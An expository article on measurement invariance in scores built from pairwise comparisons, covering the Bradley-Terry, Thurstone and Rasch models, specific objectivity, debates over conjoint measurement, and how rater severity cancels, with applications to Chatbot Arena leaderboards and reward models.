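# Measurement invariance in scores built from pairwise comparisons

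## Scores, comparisons and the meaning of invariance

Pairwise comparison assigns numbers to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the merit of an essay or the helpfulness of an answer. Raters choose the better of two items, and a statistical model turns their verdicts into a score for each item. Measurement invariance means that, when the true level of the quality is held fixed, the verdicts do not depend on who gave them or under what conditions. This property allows the score to count as a measurement. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with tests and scales, developed the idea for exams and attitude questionnaires. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because public chatbot rankings and the reward models that developers use in training are both based on pairwise verdicts.

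The first example is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request, two unnamed language models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer, or marks them as tied or both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that by January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. They chose pairs over absolute marks because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard, and a voter who only has to pick the better of two answers doesn't need one.

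An *object* is anything that receives a score. On the Arena the objects are language models; elsewhere they may be single answers or pupils' essays. The *prompt* is the request on which two objects are compared, and the *rater* is the person or model that judges them. A rater that is a language model is usually called an *LLM judge*. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes using GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, as an inexpensive way to approximate human preferences.

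The word "item" can mislead because it has two meanings. In psychometrics, an item is a question on a test, and the equivalent in a comparison of chatbots is the prompt. Much of the pairwise literature uses "item" for the things compared, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth do in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Cattelan (2012) calls them "objects" in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

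### From votes to logits

Suppose 100 raters compare object A with object B, and 73 prefer A, so the proportion preferring A is p = 0.73. The *odds* in A's favour are p/(1 − p), or 0.73/0.27, which is about 2.7 to 1. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), here about 0.99. An even split has a logit of 0. If only 27 raters had preferred A, the logit would have been −0.99.

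The *Bradley-Terry model* gives every object a score *s* and sets the logit of a preference equal to the difference between two scores:

ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

So with the 73 votes, A scores one logit above B. A gap of half a logit corresponds to a preference of 62%, and a gap of two logits to 88%. Many papers write the same model with positive strengths *u* instead of scores, as P(A beats B) = *u*<sub>A</sub>/(*u*<sub>A</sub> + *u*<sub>B</sub>), where the score is the logarithm of the strength.

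With two objects, the difference in scores is just another way to express the split of votes, so testing the model takes at least three. If A is one logit above B, and B is one logit above C, then A must be two logits above C, and raters comparing A and C must prefer A about 88% of the time. If they prefer A 70% of the time, the model is wrong. In general, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the whole model from this condition alone in 1955.

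In a survey that Cattelan reprints, researchers asked 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics to choose, for each pair of six European universities, where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Among students who stated a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Stockholm by 203 to 70. Those are gaps of 0.715 and 1.065 logits, so London should score 1.78 logits above Stockholm and win 86% of the votes between them. It won 250 to 34, which is 88%. The difference is about 0.2 logits, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The six universities make fifteen pairs, and a fitting program finds the scores that make all fifteen results together most probable, so every score depends on all the votes.

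The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The votes therefore cannot determine where zero is, and the analyst has to choose. Cattelan sets Stockholm to 0, Chiang and colleagues set one of their language models to 0, and another common choice is to make all the scores sum to zero. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own. Cattelan notes that two raters can give identical preferences even if one likes every object and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, researchers can compare scores from two separate studies only if at least one object appears in both.

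The *Rasch model* has the same shape, but a person meets a test item where the Bradley-Terry model has two objects meeting:

ln [ P(person succeeds on item) / P(person fails on item) ] = ability − difficulty

In the Rasch model, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. A pupil whose ability is one logit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a short note in a Rasch newsletter, prints this formula together with that of Zermelo's model, now usually called the Bradley-Terry model, and finds that they differ only in what is paired. Because the Rasch model pairs a pupil with a question, it has a term for the question. A vote on the Arena comes from a rater who read two answers to a prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula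 has no term for the rater or the prompt.

### Where the models came from

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, set out the first model of this family in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that each look at an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, gives the observer an impression of its excellence, and that these impressions scatter around a typical value. When two specimens are compared, the one that makes the better impression wins. The more often one specimen beats the other, the further apart their typical values must lie. Thurstone assumed that the scatter follows the normal curve, while the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone turned to scales of political opinion and asked whether a scale would stay the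 same with different raters.

The logistic version came from chess. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) does this by finding the strengths that make the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (the paper's date varies by a year between citations), says the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952 without citing Zermelo, and may not have known of him. Arpad Elo built his chess ratings on it in the early 1960s. R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry model from the theory of choice in 1959. His axiom requires that the relative chances of choosing one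 option over another stay the same whatever other options are available, and it yields the model when applied to two options at a time. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his model for intelligence and attainment tests in 1960.

### What invariance means

A ruler should give the same length for a table whether a carpenter or a child holds it. If the reading changes with the holder, it is partly a fact about the holder. Measurement invariance puts this requirement in terms of probability. Write *y* for a response, θ for the true level of the attribute and *z* for the group or condition in which someone obtained the response. Invariance holds when, for every *y*, θ and *z*,

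P(*y* | θ, *z*) = P(*y* | θ)

where the bar stands for "given". Once θ is known, knowing *z* as well does not improve the prediction. In a pairwise comparison the response is "A beats B", the true level is the pair of scores, and *z* may be the rater, the month or the prompt.

Because invariance is defined "given the true level", two schools can have different pass rates on an algebra question without violating it, if one school teaches more algebra. Invariance fails only if pupils of equal ability have different chances of passing depending on their school. Likewise, a chatbot may win fewer votes in June than in March because stronger opponents have arrived, but invariance would fail only if its chance of beating an unchanged opponent had changed. Factor analysts divide invariance into ordered levels, and Rasch asked for a stricter property, which he called specific objectivity.

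Thurstone had the idea of invariance in 1928 and illustrated it with a yardstick, which nobody could trust if it measured differently on a rug than on a picture or a sheet of paper. He applied this to statements about war. If 85% of militarists say that one statement is more militaristic than another, substantially the same proportion of pacifists should say so. He proposed testing this by building two scales from the same statements, one from the judgments of several hundred militarists and one from those of several hundred pacifists, and checking whether the values agreed. In a footnote he allowed the neutral point to fall on different statements for the two groups as long as the distances between statements matched, which is right for a scale on which only differences are meaningful. He treated invariance as an assumption that still needed evidence, and warned that the test might be severe.

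In votes from the Arena, one kind of response fails the definition while another, on the same objects, seems to pass. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, and it rose in every pair. The rise also appeared within the same voter over time, and controls for the prompts did not remove it, so the absolute verdict depended on when people gave it. During 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), so the relative verdict apparently did not depend on time. Still, an average over many pairs can stay flat while individual pairs drift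 in opposite directions, and time is only one of the conditions that *z* might stand for.

A fitting program returns Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the votes are invariant, and it does not report a lack of invariance unless asked to check for it. Error bars do not reveal the problem either. Chiang and colleagues use standard errors that remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is false, but the resulting interval covers the best-fitting score for votes from a particular mix of people and prompts. More votes narrow the interval, but the score is still specific to that mix.

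### Leaderboards and reward models

A *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by score. The Arena's leaderboard grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) recounts. The project was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. It first published Elo ratings, then switched to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better suited to statistical estimation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). New and leading models may appear in more battles, and the calculation reweights the votes to compensate.

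A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that raters have compared, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Here the objects are responses, and raters have never seen most of the responses that a reward model scores. The training comparisons can also come from few raters. In a comparison of preference datasets, Chiang and colleagues list 90,051 users for the Arena's 243,329 conversations, and 143 for the 338,704 conversations in HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

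Scores of both kinds might wrongly depend on the raters, on the other objects in the comparison, or on the prompts. The raters matter if a different crowd, or an LLM judge, would put a different distance between the same two objects. The other objects matter if adding C and D to the votes changes the distance between A and B, even though A and B are unchanged. The prompts matter if the distance depends on the mix of requests. Suppose model A beats model B on 73% of programming requests and loses to B on 73% of requests for poems. With equal numbers of each, A wins half the votes and the gap is 0 logits. If 80% of the requests concern programming, A wins 64% of the votes and the gap is 0.57 logits. On programming requests alone, the gap is 1 logit. The gap changes only because the mix of requests does, since the models and the voters' tastes are the same in all three cases.

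## What the Rasch model requires, and why

In 1951 Georg Rasch had to work out for the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs how reading had developed in 125 young adults who had received extra teaching at school because they read badly. The schools had tested these pupils repeatedly, but had given them harder texts as they improved. A child who made ten mistakes in an easy text one year and ten in a hard text the next had made progress, but the two counts could not show how much. To find out, Rasch had about 500 pupils each read two or three of the texts, an experiment he describes in *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977). Their mistakes in one text were roughly proportional to their mistakes in another. If every pupil makes twice as many mistakes in a hard text as in an easy one, the factor of two is a property of the texts, and an analyst can use it to compare children who read different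 ones.

Earlier methods dealt with this problem by adjusting for whole groups. Engelhard's *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch* compares two of them with Rasch's method. When two year groups took the same items, Edward Thorndike corrected for the difference in their average ability, and Thurstone also corrected for the difference in spread. Both usually assumed that ability follows a normal curve within each group. Rasch instead gave each person a separate parameter, so that he could leave the population out of the model. In 1961 he wrote that a comparison of two people should not depend on which items they took or who else took them, and that a comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them or which other items were in the test.

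### Objects, agents and ashtrays

Rasch stated the requirement in terms general enough for any science. An *object* comes into contact with an *agent*, and the contact has an *outcome*. In a school test, the objects are pupils, the agents are items, and the outcomes are right and wrong answers. When people compare chatbots, the models are the objects, and the prompts, raters and opponents are all agents because they bring out the differences between models. The *frame of reference* is the specified set of objects, agents and possible outcomes. Rasch began with *determinate* frames, in which the same object and agent always produce the same outcome.

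To compare two objects, an investigator exposes both to the same agent and applies a rule to the two outcomes. The result is a statement about the objects, which Rasch called a *comparator*. It may change when the investigator picks another agent. Rasch's illustration was a choice between two ashtrays, which he imagined dropping from six heights:

| Height of fall | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (highest) |
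|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ashtray | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks |
| Light ashtray | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |

Suppose the rule is to call the heavy ashtray more solid if it survives a fall that breaks the light one. It is then more solid at heights 3 and 4, and the other four heights show no difference. Rasch called such a comparison *local* because the result depends on the agent. A weaker rule is to check only whether the heavy ashtray is at least as solid as the light one. It is at all six heights, so this comparison is *global*.

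Comparisons are *specifically objective* when some rule gives a global result for every pair of objects in the frame. The result then depends on nothing in the frame except the two objects and their observed outcomes. Rasch added the word "specific" because the claim applies only within the frame. For example, comparisons of ashtrays might be specifically objective on a wooden floor but not on a stone one. He parodied the opposite case with a comparison of the volumes of a glass and a bottle in which the result depended on the heights of the books on a shelf.

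### Main Theorem I

The ashtrays yield an order but no distance, since nothing in the table shows how much more solid the heavy one is. Rasch's first main theorem concerns frames that can yield distances. Suppose that a single number *b* describes each object, a single number *d* describes each agent, and the outcome is a number *x* that depends smoothly on both. Specifically objective comparisons are possible if and only if one can rescale the three numbers, without disturbing their order (or by exactly reversing it), so that

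*x*′ = *b*′ + *d*′

A sum is enough because, when objects 1 and 2 meet the same agent, the agent's number cancels and their rescaled outcomes differ by *b*₁′ − *b*₂′. The theorem adds the converse, that a relation is enough only if some rescaling turns it into a sum. This rescaling is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so differences between objects have a definite size once the unit is chosen.

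Rasch's main example was the behaviour of gases. Suppose a fixed amount of gas in a vessel is heated from 27°C to 87°C. If the pressure starts at 100 units, it rises to about 120. In a vessel half the size, it starts at 200 and rises to about 240. The difference in pressure depends on the vessel (20 units in one, 40 in the other), but the ratio is 1.2 in both. Pressure is proportional to absolute temperature divided by volume, and taking logarithms turns this into a sum. The right way to compare two temperatures is therefore by the ratio of the pressures. An investigator who subtracted the pressures instead would wrongly conclude that the comparison depends on the vessel.

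### How ability drops out

The same pupil may miss an easy item and get a harder one right, so a model can only give probabilities. Rasch had used probabilities in his reading tests before he understood why his method worked. In 1959 he explained to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch how he modelled the number of words a pupil reads in a given time, using one number for the pupil's speed and one for the easiness of the text. Suppose two texts are equally easy and a pupil reads a total of 100 words from them. The chance that 55 come from the first text and 45 from the second is the same as the chance of 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, whether the pupil reads fast or slowly. Frisch was astonished that the pupil's speed had disappeared from the formula. A few days later Rasch understood why Frisch was astonished, and began to ask which other models had this property.

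The model for right and wrong answers has it too, as Douglas and Wright (1986), in *The Two Category Model for Objective Measurement*, show in detail. Take a person of ability θ and two items with difficulties δ₁ and δ₂. In the Rasch model the odds of a right answer are

*o*₁ = exp(θ − δ₁) on item 1 and *o*₂ = exp(θ − δ₂) on item 2

The probability of a right answer is *o*/(1 + *o*), and the probability of a wrong one is 1/(1 + *o*). Given the person's ability, one answer does not influence the other, so the probabilities multiply:

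P(item 1 right, item 2 wrong) = *o*₁ / [(1 + *o*₁)(1 + *o*₂)]

P(item 1 wrong, item 2 right) = *o*₂ / [(1 + *o*₁)(1 + *o*₂)]

People who get both items right, or both wrong, reveal nothing about which item is harder. The analyst sets them aside and keeps those with exactly one right answer. Among these people, the odds that item 1 was the one they got right are the first probability divided by the second. The long denominators cancel, which leaves

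*o*₁ / *o*₂ = exp(θ − δ₁) / exp(θ − δ₂) = exp(δ₂ − δ₁)

The ability θ has gone. The logit of these odds is simply δ₂ − δ₁, the difference in difficulty.

Suppose item 1 has difficulty 0 and item 2 has difficulty 1. A pupil of ability 0 gets exactly one of them right half the time. A pupil of ability 3 gets exactly one right only 16% of the time, because the abler pupil usually gets both. But when either pupil gets exactly one right, in 73% of cases it is item 1. A class of weak pupils and a class of strong ones will therefore give the same estimate of the difference in difficulty between the items, apart from chance variation, although the strong class must be larger for its estimate to be as precise.

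This also lets the analyst check whether the gap in difficulty between two items is fixed. In an example from *Deducing the Measurement Model* (Wright and Stone, 1999), 90% of the people who got exactly one of the two items right got item *j* right and 10% got item *i* right, a ratio of 9 to 1, or 2.2 logits. If further groups give similar ratios, such as 9.5 or 8.5 to 1, the analyst can treat the gap as fixed. If the ratio varies substantially from group to group, something other than difficulty is affecting it, and the two items have no single gap to report.

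The argument also applies to two people and one item. Wright and Linacre (1987), in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity*, consider the occasions when exactly one of two people succeeds. The log-odds that person *n* succeeded rather than person *m* are θₙ − θₘ, whatever the item's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the two people as the competitors. David Andrich used this connection between Rasch's model and paired comparison in 1978.

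The opponent's strength cancels in the same way in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A and B each face C, and we keep only the occasions when exactly one of them beats C. The odds that it was A are *u*<sub>A</sub>/*u*<sub>B</sub>, the ratio of A's strength to B's. If the model holds, a comparison of A and B through a shared opponent therefore does not depend on which opponent they share.

The statistical term for this cancellation is *sufficiency*. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if the rest of the data add no information about the parameter once the statistic is known. In the Rasch model, the number of right answers is sufficient for ability, so two pupils who each got 12 of 20 items right receive the same estimate, even if one missed easy items and got hard ones right. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, cite a proof by the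 Danish statistician Erling Andersen that no other model has this property. Sufficiency lets an analyst treat everyone with the same total as if they had the same ability, which makes the difficulties easy to estimate.

### Why other models fail the requirement

The argument so far shows that the Rasch model is sufficient for specific objectivity. Douglas and Wright review the proofs that it is also necessary. They start from an unknown function that gives the probability of a right answer from one number for the person and one for the item, and they look for a comparison of two items that the person's ability does not affect. This comparison has to be a conditional probability, because only division can remove the ability. It also has to be limited to people who answered exactly one of the two items correctly. If the analyst also includes people with two wrong answers, ability stays in the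 formula even when the items are equally hard.

For any model, the logit of that comparison equals the person's logit on item 1 minus their logit on item 2, so the requirement is that this difference be the same for everyone. In 1968, Rasch proved algebraically that this requirement leads to his model. He chose a reference item and a reference person, and showed that a person's logit on any item must equal their logit on the reference item plus a constant that belongs to the item. The logit on the reference item can serve as the person's ability and the constant as the item's easiness, which gives the Rasch model. Edward Roskam and Paul Jansen reached the same result using calculus. They showed that if the difference is the same at every level of ability, the logits on all items must rise at the same rate as ability rises, so their curves are parallel.

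These proofs rule out a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer to account for guessing. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a pupil who knows nothing still has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Two such items can therefore look equally hard for very weak pupils, who are all guessing, even though they differ in difficulty for strong pupils.

They also rule out the normal curve, which Main Theorem I alone does not. Perline and colleagues point out that a model with equal discriminations and a normal curve in place of the logistic one is also additive after a suitable rescaling of the probabilities. If an investigator could observe probabilities directly, comparisons under that model would be specifically objective. But a test yields only right and wrong answers, and under the normal curve ability does not cancel from them. When two items have difficulties of 0 and 1 on the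 normal scale, people of ability 0 who get exactly one right get the easier one right 84% of the time, and people of ability 3 do so 95% of the time. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model usually give very similar scores, but only the logistic form lets the analyst remove a parameter by conditioning.

### When items discriminate unequally

*Discrimination* is how sharply an item separates abler people from less able ones. The *two-parameter model* allows each item its own discrimination *a*, which multiplies the distance between ability and difficulty:

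ln [ P(right) / P(wrong) ] = *a*(θ − δ)

On a graph of the logit against ability, *a* is the slope of the line. Consider a flat item with slope 0.5 and difficulty 0, and a steep item with slope 2 and difficulty 0.5:

| | Person at −1 | Person at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on the flat item | −0.5 (38% right) | 1 (73% right) |
| Logit on the steep item | −3 (5% right) | 3 (95% right) |
| Flat item's share when exactly one is right | 92% | 12% |

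The flat item is easier for the person at −1 and harder for the person at 2. The two lines cross at an ability of two thirds, where both items have a 58% chance of a right answer. Neither item is therefore harder for everybody, and ability no longer cancels among people with exactly one right answer. The distance between people also depends on the item, because the unit differs between items. The two people in the table are in the same order on both items, but they are 1.5 logits apart on the flat one and 6 logits apart on the steep one.

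An analyst can still fit the Rasch model to these items, but the estimated difference in difficulty will depend on the pupils. The steep item will come out 2.5 logits harder if the pupils are all at −1, and 2 logits easier if they are all at 2. Specific objectivity is a property of the model, and it carries over to data only if the data fit. Analysts need to check the fit separately, with tests that compare the estimates from different groups.

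Yet these two items can satisfy measurement invariance in the ordinary sense. Suppose that at each of two schools, a pupil at −1 has a 38% chance on the flat item and a 5% chance on the steep one, and that the chances also match between schools at every other level of ability. Once a pupil's ability is known, knowing the school doesn't improve the prediction, which is all the definition requires. But if the pupils at one school are all at −1 and those at the other are all at 2, the steep item will be harder at the first school and the flat item harder at the second, although neither item favours either school.

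Rasch also requires the gap between two items to be the same for weak and strong pupils. If the Rasch model holds for both schools together, with one difficulty for each item, then ordinary invariance follows, because the probability of a right answer depends only on ability and difficulty. Rasch's requirement is stronger than ordinary invariance, which can hold when the Rasch model does not, as the flat and steep items show.

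Rasch encountered unequal slopes in an experiment on feeding pigs. Fourteen piglets received one of three diets, and the experimenters weighed them about every five days. The logarithm of each piglet's weight followed a common growth curve, but each piglet had its own starting level and its own rate. The rate multiplied the common curve, just as discrimination multiplies ability. Rasch concluded that no comparison of two piglets' weights on the same day could be independent of their age. He kept the requirement of independence but compared how much the piglets grew between two ages instead. On the logarithmic scale, this growth is the piglet's rate times a number that depends on the period, and taking logarithms again turns the product into a sum.

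### Additive conjoint measurement

Some supporters of the Rasch model also claim that it gives psychology the same kind of measurement as physics. Physical measurement is classically based on combining objects. If two lumps of clay are pressed together, for example, their weights add up. Nobody can combine two people's abilities this way, so many theorists once concluded that psychology could only put people in order. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an alternative, the theory of *additive conjoint measurement*. It needs only the order of the outcomes for different combinations of two factors, such as ability and easiness. If that order meets certain conditions, both factors have scales with a common unit on which their effects add up.

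The best-known condition is *double cancellation*. Take three people, Ann, Ben and Cas, and three items, X, Y and Z. Suppose Ben does at least as well on X as Ann does on Y, and Cas does at least as well on Y as Ben does on Z. If ability and easiness add, Cas must do at least as well on X as Ann does on Z, because Ben's ability and Y's easiness cancel when the two inequalities are added. An investigator can look for violations without assuming any particular curve.

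Perline and colleagues argue that the Rasch model is a version of this theory that tolerates error, since its logits are sums of an ability and an easiness. They tried both approaches on two data sets. The first recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, which the United States Board of Parole used to predict who would complete parole. The second was Rasch's own data from 1,094 Danish recruits who took part of an intelligence test. Double cancellation failed in 24% of the informative cases for the prisoners and in 11% for the recruits, for whom they counted only the more demanding form of the test. For comparison, they cite a study of loudness with failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Some violations will occur by chance in any table of observed proportions, and they had no statistical test to determine how many to expect.

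The prisoners' data also show that misfit is easy to miss. The overall index of fit to the Rasch model looked excellent, even slightly too good, but six of the nine items had difficulties that differed between groups with different totals. The Rasch scores still correlated at 0.997 with scores from a program that searched for the best additive scale without assuming a logistic curve, so two methods that both fit an additive scale can agree almost perfectly even when the data are not additive.

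Andrew Kyngdon rejected the larger claim in 2008. According to a reply, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), he objected that conjoint measurement maps observed relations between things into numbers, whereas the Rasch model starts from no such relations. The sums in the model concern probabilities, and nobody observes the probability that a particular pupil will get a particular item right. The reply concedes that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale, but maintains that it could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an observed relation. It regards that as an unsettled philosophical question.

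The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008), he argues that psychometricians assume that abilities and attitudes are quantities and have arranged their discipline so that the question does not come up. In a passage that Andrew Ward quotes on a website for Rasch analysts, Michell reports that textbooks attribute misfit to unequal discrimination, extra dimensions or answers that influence each other, but never mention the possibility that the attribute has no quantitative structure.

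Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, answer an earlier version of this charge. They agree that no test of the Rasch model isolates the assumption of quantity, because a misfit might equally come from a second dimension or from the wrong curve. But they argue that most scientific hypotheses can only be tested together with others, and that analysts do regularly reject such models. This defends the practice of testing models, but it doesn't show that passing a test is enough to establish a quantity.

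Michell has also raised the puzzle that distances in the Rasch model come entirely from the inconsistency of people's answers, so perfectly clean data would contain less information about quantity than noisy data. If pupils made no random errors, each would get every item below a certain difficulty right and every harder one wrong. Their answers would give an order and no distances, like the ashtray table. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) maintains against the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma that the paradox is genuine, and sees a role for conjoint measurement alongside models of this kind. The puzzle applies equally to Bradley-Terry scores. If A beats B in every vote, the votes show that A is better but put no upper limit on the gap.

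### Changing the data or changing the model

When data do not fit the Rasch model, most statisticians would give the flat and steep items separate slopes, and would add a lower limit if pupils were guessing. The Rasch school instead keeps the model and looks for what is wrong with the items, the pupils or the testing conditions. Bond (2003), in *Validity and assessment*, describes the model as a set of prescriptions for scientific measurement in the social sciences. On this view, a misfitting item has failed as a measuring instrument, and a more flexible model would only hide the failure. Wright (1988), in *Rasch Model derived from Thurstone's Scaling Requirements*, concludes that models with extra item parameters cannot produce a scale independent of the people who supplied the data.

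The British statistician Harvey Goldstein thought this was backwards. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, quote his complaint that it comes close to saying "the data have to fit the preconceived model". He also called it extremely restrictive to require the same order of item difficulty for every individual, and saw no theoretical reason to want it. Linacre replies that the order of difficulty defines what the test measures. If division is harder than addition only for some pupils, a teacher can no longer tell from a score which of the two a pupil is likely to have mastered without also knowing what kind of pupil it is.

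Goldstein also argued that item characteristics are as independent of the group in the rival models as in Rasch's. Linacre answers with a simulation that generates answers from 1,000 people to 200 items under each model, splits the people into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, and estimates the difficulties in each half. He says that only the Rasch model, or something close to it, will give matching estimates, though he prints no results. The design favours his side because it sorts people by their number of right answers, which is a sufficient statistic in the Rasch model and in none of its rivals. If the analyst split people by age or school instead, and assumed the right distribution of ability, a correct two-parameter model should also recover the same item parameters in both groups, up to the choice of zero and unit. The rival models do contain stable item parameters, as Goldstein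 says, but Linacre is right that estimating them takes an assumption the Rasch model can do without. Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who defend the more flexible models, acknowledge that once slopes vary, the analyst has to assume how ability is distributed in the population, often as a normal curve, and that this assumption may be wrong.

Discarding items that fit poorly can also narrow what a test covers. If the flat item is the only one that requires pupils to explain their reasoning, a test without it may fit better but no longer covers reasoning. Good fit does not guarantee that a test measures only one thing. Goldstein noted that a balanced mixture of two kinds of mathematics can appear to conform to the Rasch model. Linacre accepts this and recommends looking for a second dimension in the residuals, the differences between the observed responses and the model's predictions.

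The necessity proofs show that anyone who wants specific objectivity from right and wrong answers must use the Rasch model. Both sides can accept that result, so it doesn't settle whether measurement needs specific objectivity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that it does not. They treat an ability as something that exists before anyone tests it, and see no reason why every item should be equally sensitive to it. A badly worded item might lead some very able people to look for a subtle answer and miss the expected one. The item could then be harder than another item for them but easier for everyone else, and still be informative, as long as abler people generally do better on it. They add that slopes can take any value on a continuum, so a real set of items is extremely unlikely to have exactly equal slopes.

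If so, the Rasch model is never exactly true of a test, and the practical question is how large a departure an analyst can accept. William Fisher, Linacre's co-author, says this depends on what the test is used for. Screening tests can tolerate the most uncertainty about the position of their items, followed by tests that hold schools to account, diagnostic tests, and research into very small effects.

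## What comparing in pairs does to differences between raters

Suppose two examiners mark the same two essays out of 100. One gives them 62 and 55. The other is stricter and gives them 52 and 45. Both put the first essay seven marks ahead, so both would call it the better one. A rater's *severity* is how strict the rater is with all objects alike. Comparing objects in pairs seems to remove its effect, because the rater is equally strict with both.

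Educational assessment already relies on this argument. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays in pairs instead of marking them. They point out that exam boards use mark schemes, train examiners and adjust marks to cancel the biases of individual examiners. Whitehouse and Pollitt expect pairwise comparison to cancel these biases without such measures, but whether it does depends on the kind of bias.

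### How severity cancels

In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, put the argument into algebra. He started from Thurstone's model of scattered impressions. Thurstone had remarked that a reader in a generous mood will think a little better of both handwriting specimens, but he counted mood as part of the scatter and gave it no symbol. Andrich was surprised by the omission and added a parameter for the rater. If τ is the rater's severity, *s* is an object's score and ε is a random error, the rater's impressions of two objects are

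impression of A = *s*<sub>A</sub> − τ + ε<sub>A</sub>

impression of B = *s*<sub>B</sub> − τ + ε<sub>B</sub>

The rater chooses A if the first impression is higher than the second, so the verdict depends only on the difference between them:

difference = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>B</sub>

The severity τ no longer appears, so two raters who differ only in severity have the same chance of choosing A. Andrich obtained the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that errors have the same spread for all raters and objects, and by replacing Thurstone's normal curve with the logistic curve. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point once their units match.

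This also explains why one of Thurstone's shortcuts worked. His general equation contained a correlation between a rater's two impressions, since a generous mood raises both, but in his own analyses he set it to zero. Suppose severity varies among raters with variance *V*<sub>τ</sub>, and each error has variance *V*<sub>ε</sub>. An analyst who treats severity as scatter gives each impression the variance *V*<sub>τ</sub> + *V*<sub>ε</sub>, and the two impressions share the part *V*<sub>τ</sub>. The variance of their difference is then

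2(*V*<sub>τ</sub> + *V*<sub>ε</sub>) − 2*V*<sub>τ</sub> = 2*V*<sub>ε</sub>

An analyst who removes severity first gets 2*V*<sub>ε</sub> directly, without having to account for a correlation. This works however widely severity varies among the raters, and it doesn't require assuming that severity is normally distributed.

### The same result by conditioning

Instead of comparing objects, raters could look at one at a time and say whether it is acceptable. If the logit of acceptance is the object's score minus the rater's severity, this is the Rasch model. Each rater's severity now affects the answers, but the analyst can remove it in the way that removed ability from the school test, by keeping only the cases in which a rater accepted exactly one of two objects. Suppose A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0:

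| | Lenient rater (severity −1) | Severe rater (severity 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | 88% | 12% |
| Accepts B | 73% | 5% |
| Accepts exactly one of the two | 32% | 16% |
| If exactly one, it is A | 73% | 73% |
| Prefers A in a direct comparison | 73% | 73% |

The last two rows always agree because both designs estimate the gap with the same equation. Andrich says that the Rasch analyst eliminates the rater statistically, while paired comparison does so experimentally. This equivalence is the main argument that pairwise scores don't depend on the rater.

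With separate judgements, the analyst learns nothing about the gap between A and B from 68% of lenient raters and 84% of severe ones, whereas in a paired comparison every rater picks one of the two. But comparisons contain no information about severity, so they cannot show whether the raters thought either object was good. Separate judgements can place both the objects and the raters on the scale.

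Rising severity would also explain why, in the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, "both are bad" verdicts became more common while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

Andrich's evidence came from a 1978 study by Howard Wainer and two colleagues on events that force people to change their lives. People from four communities responded to the events one at a time, and 51 events fitted the Rasch model and kept the same relative values in all four communities. Two groups of students then compared five of these events in pairs. In each group, the values from the paired comparisons matched those from the separate responses after adjusting the scale's zero point and unit.

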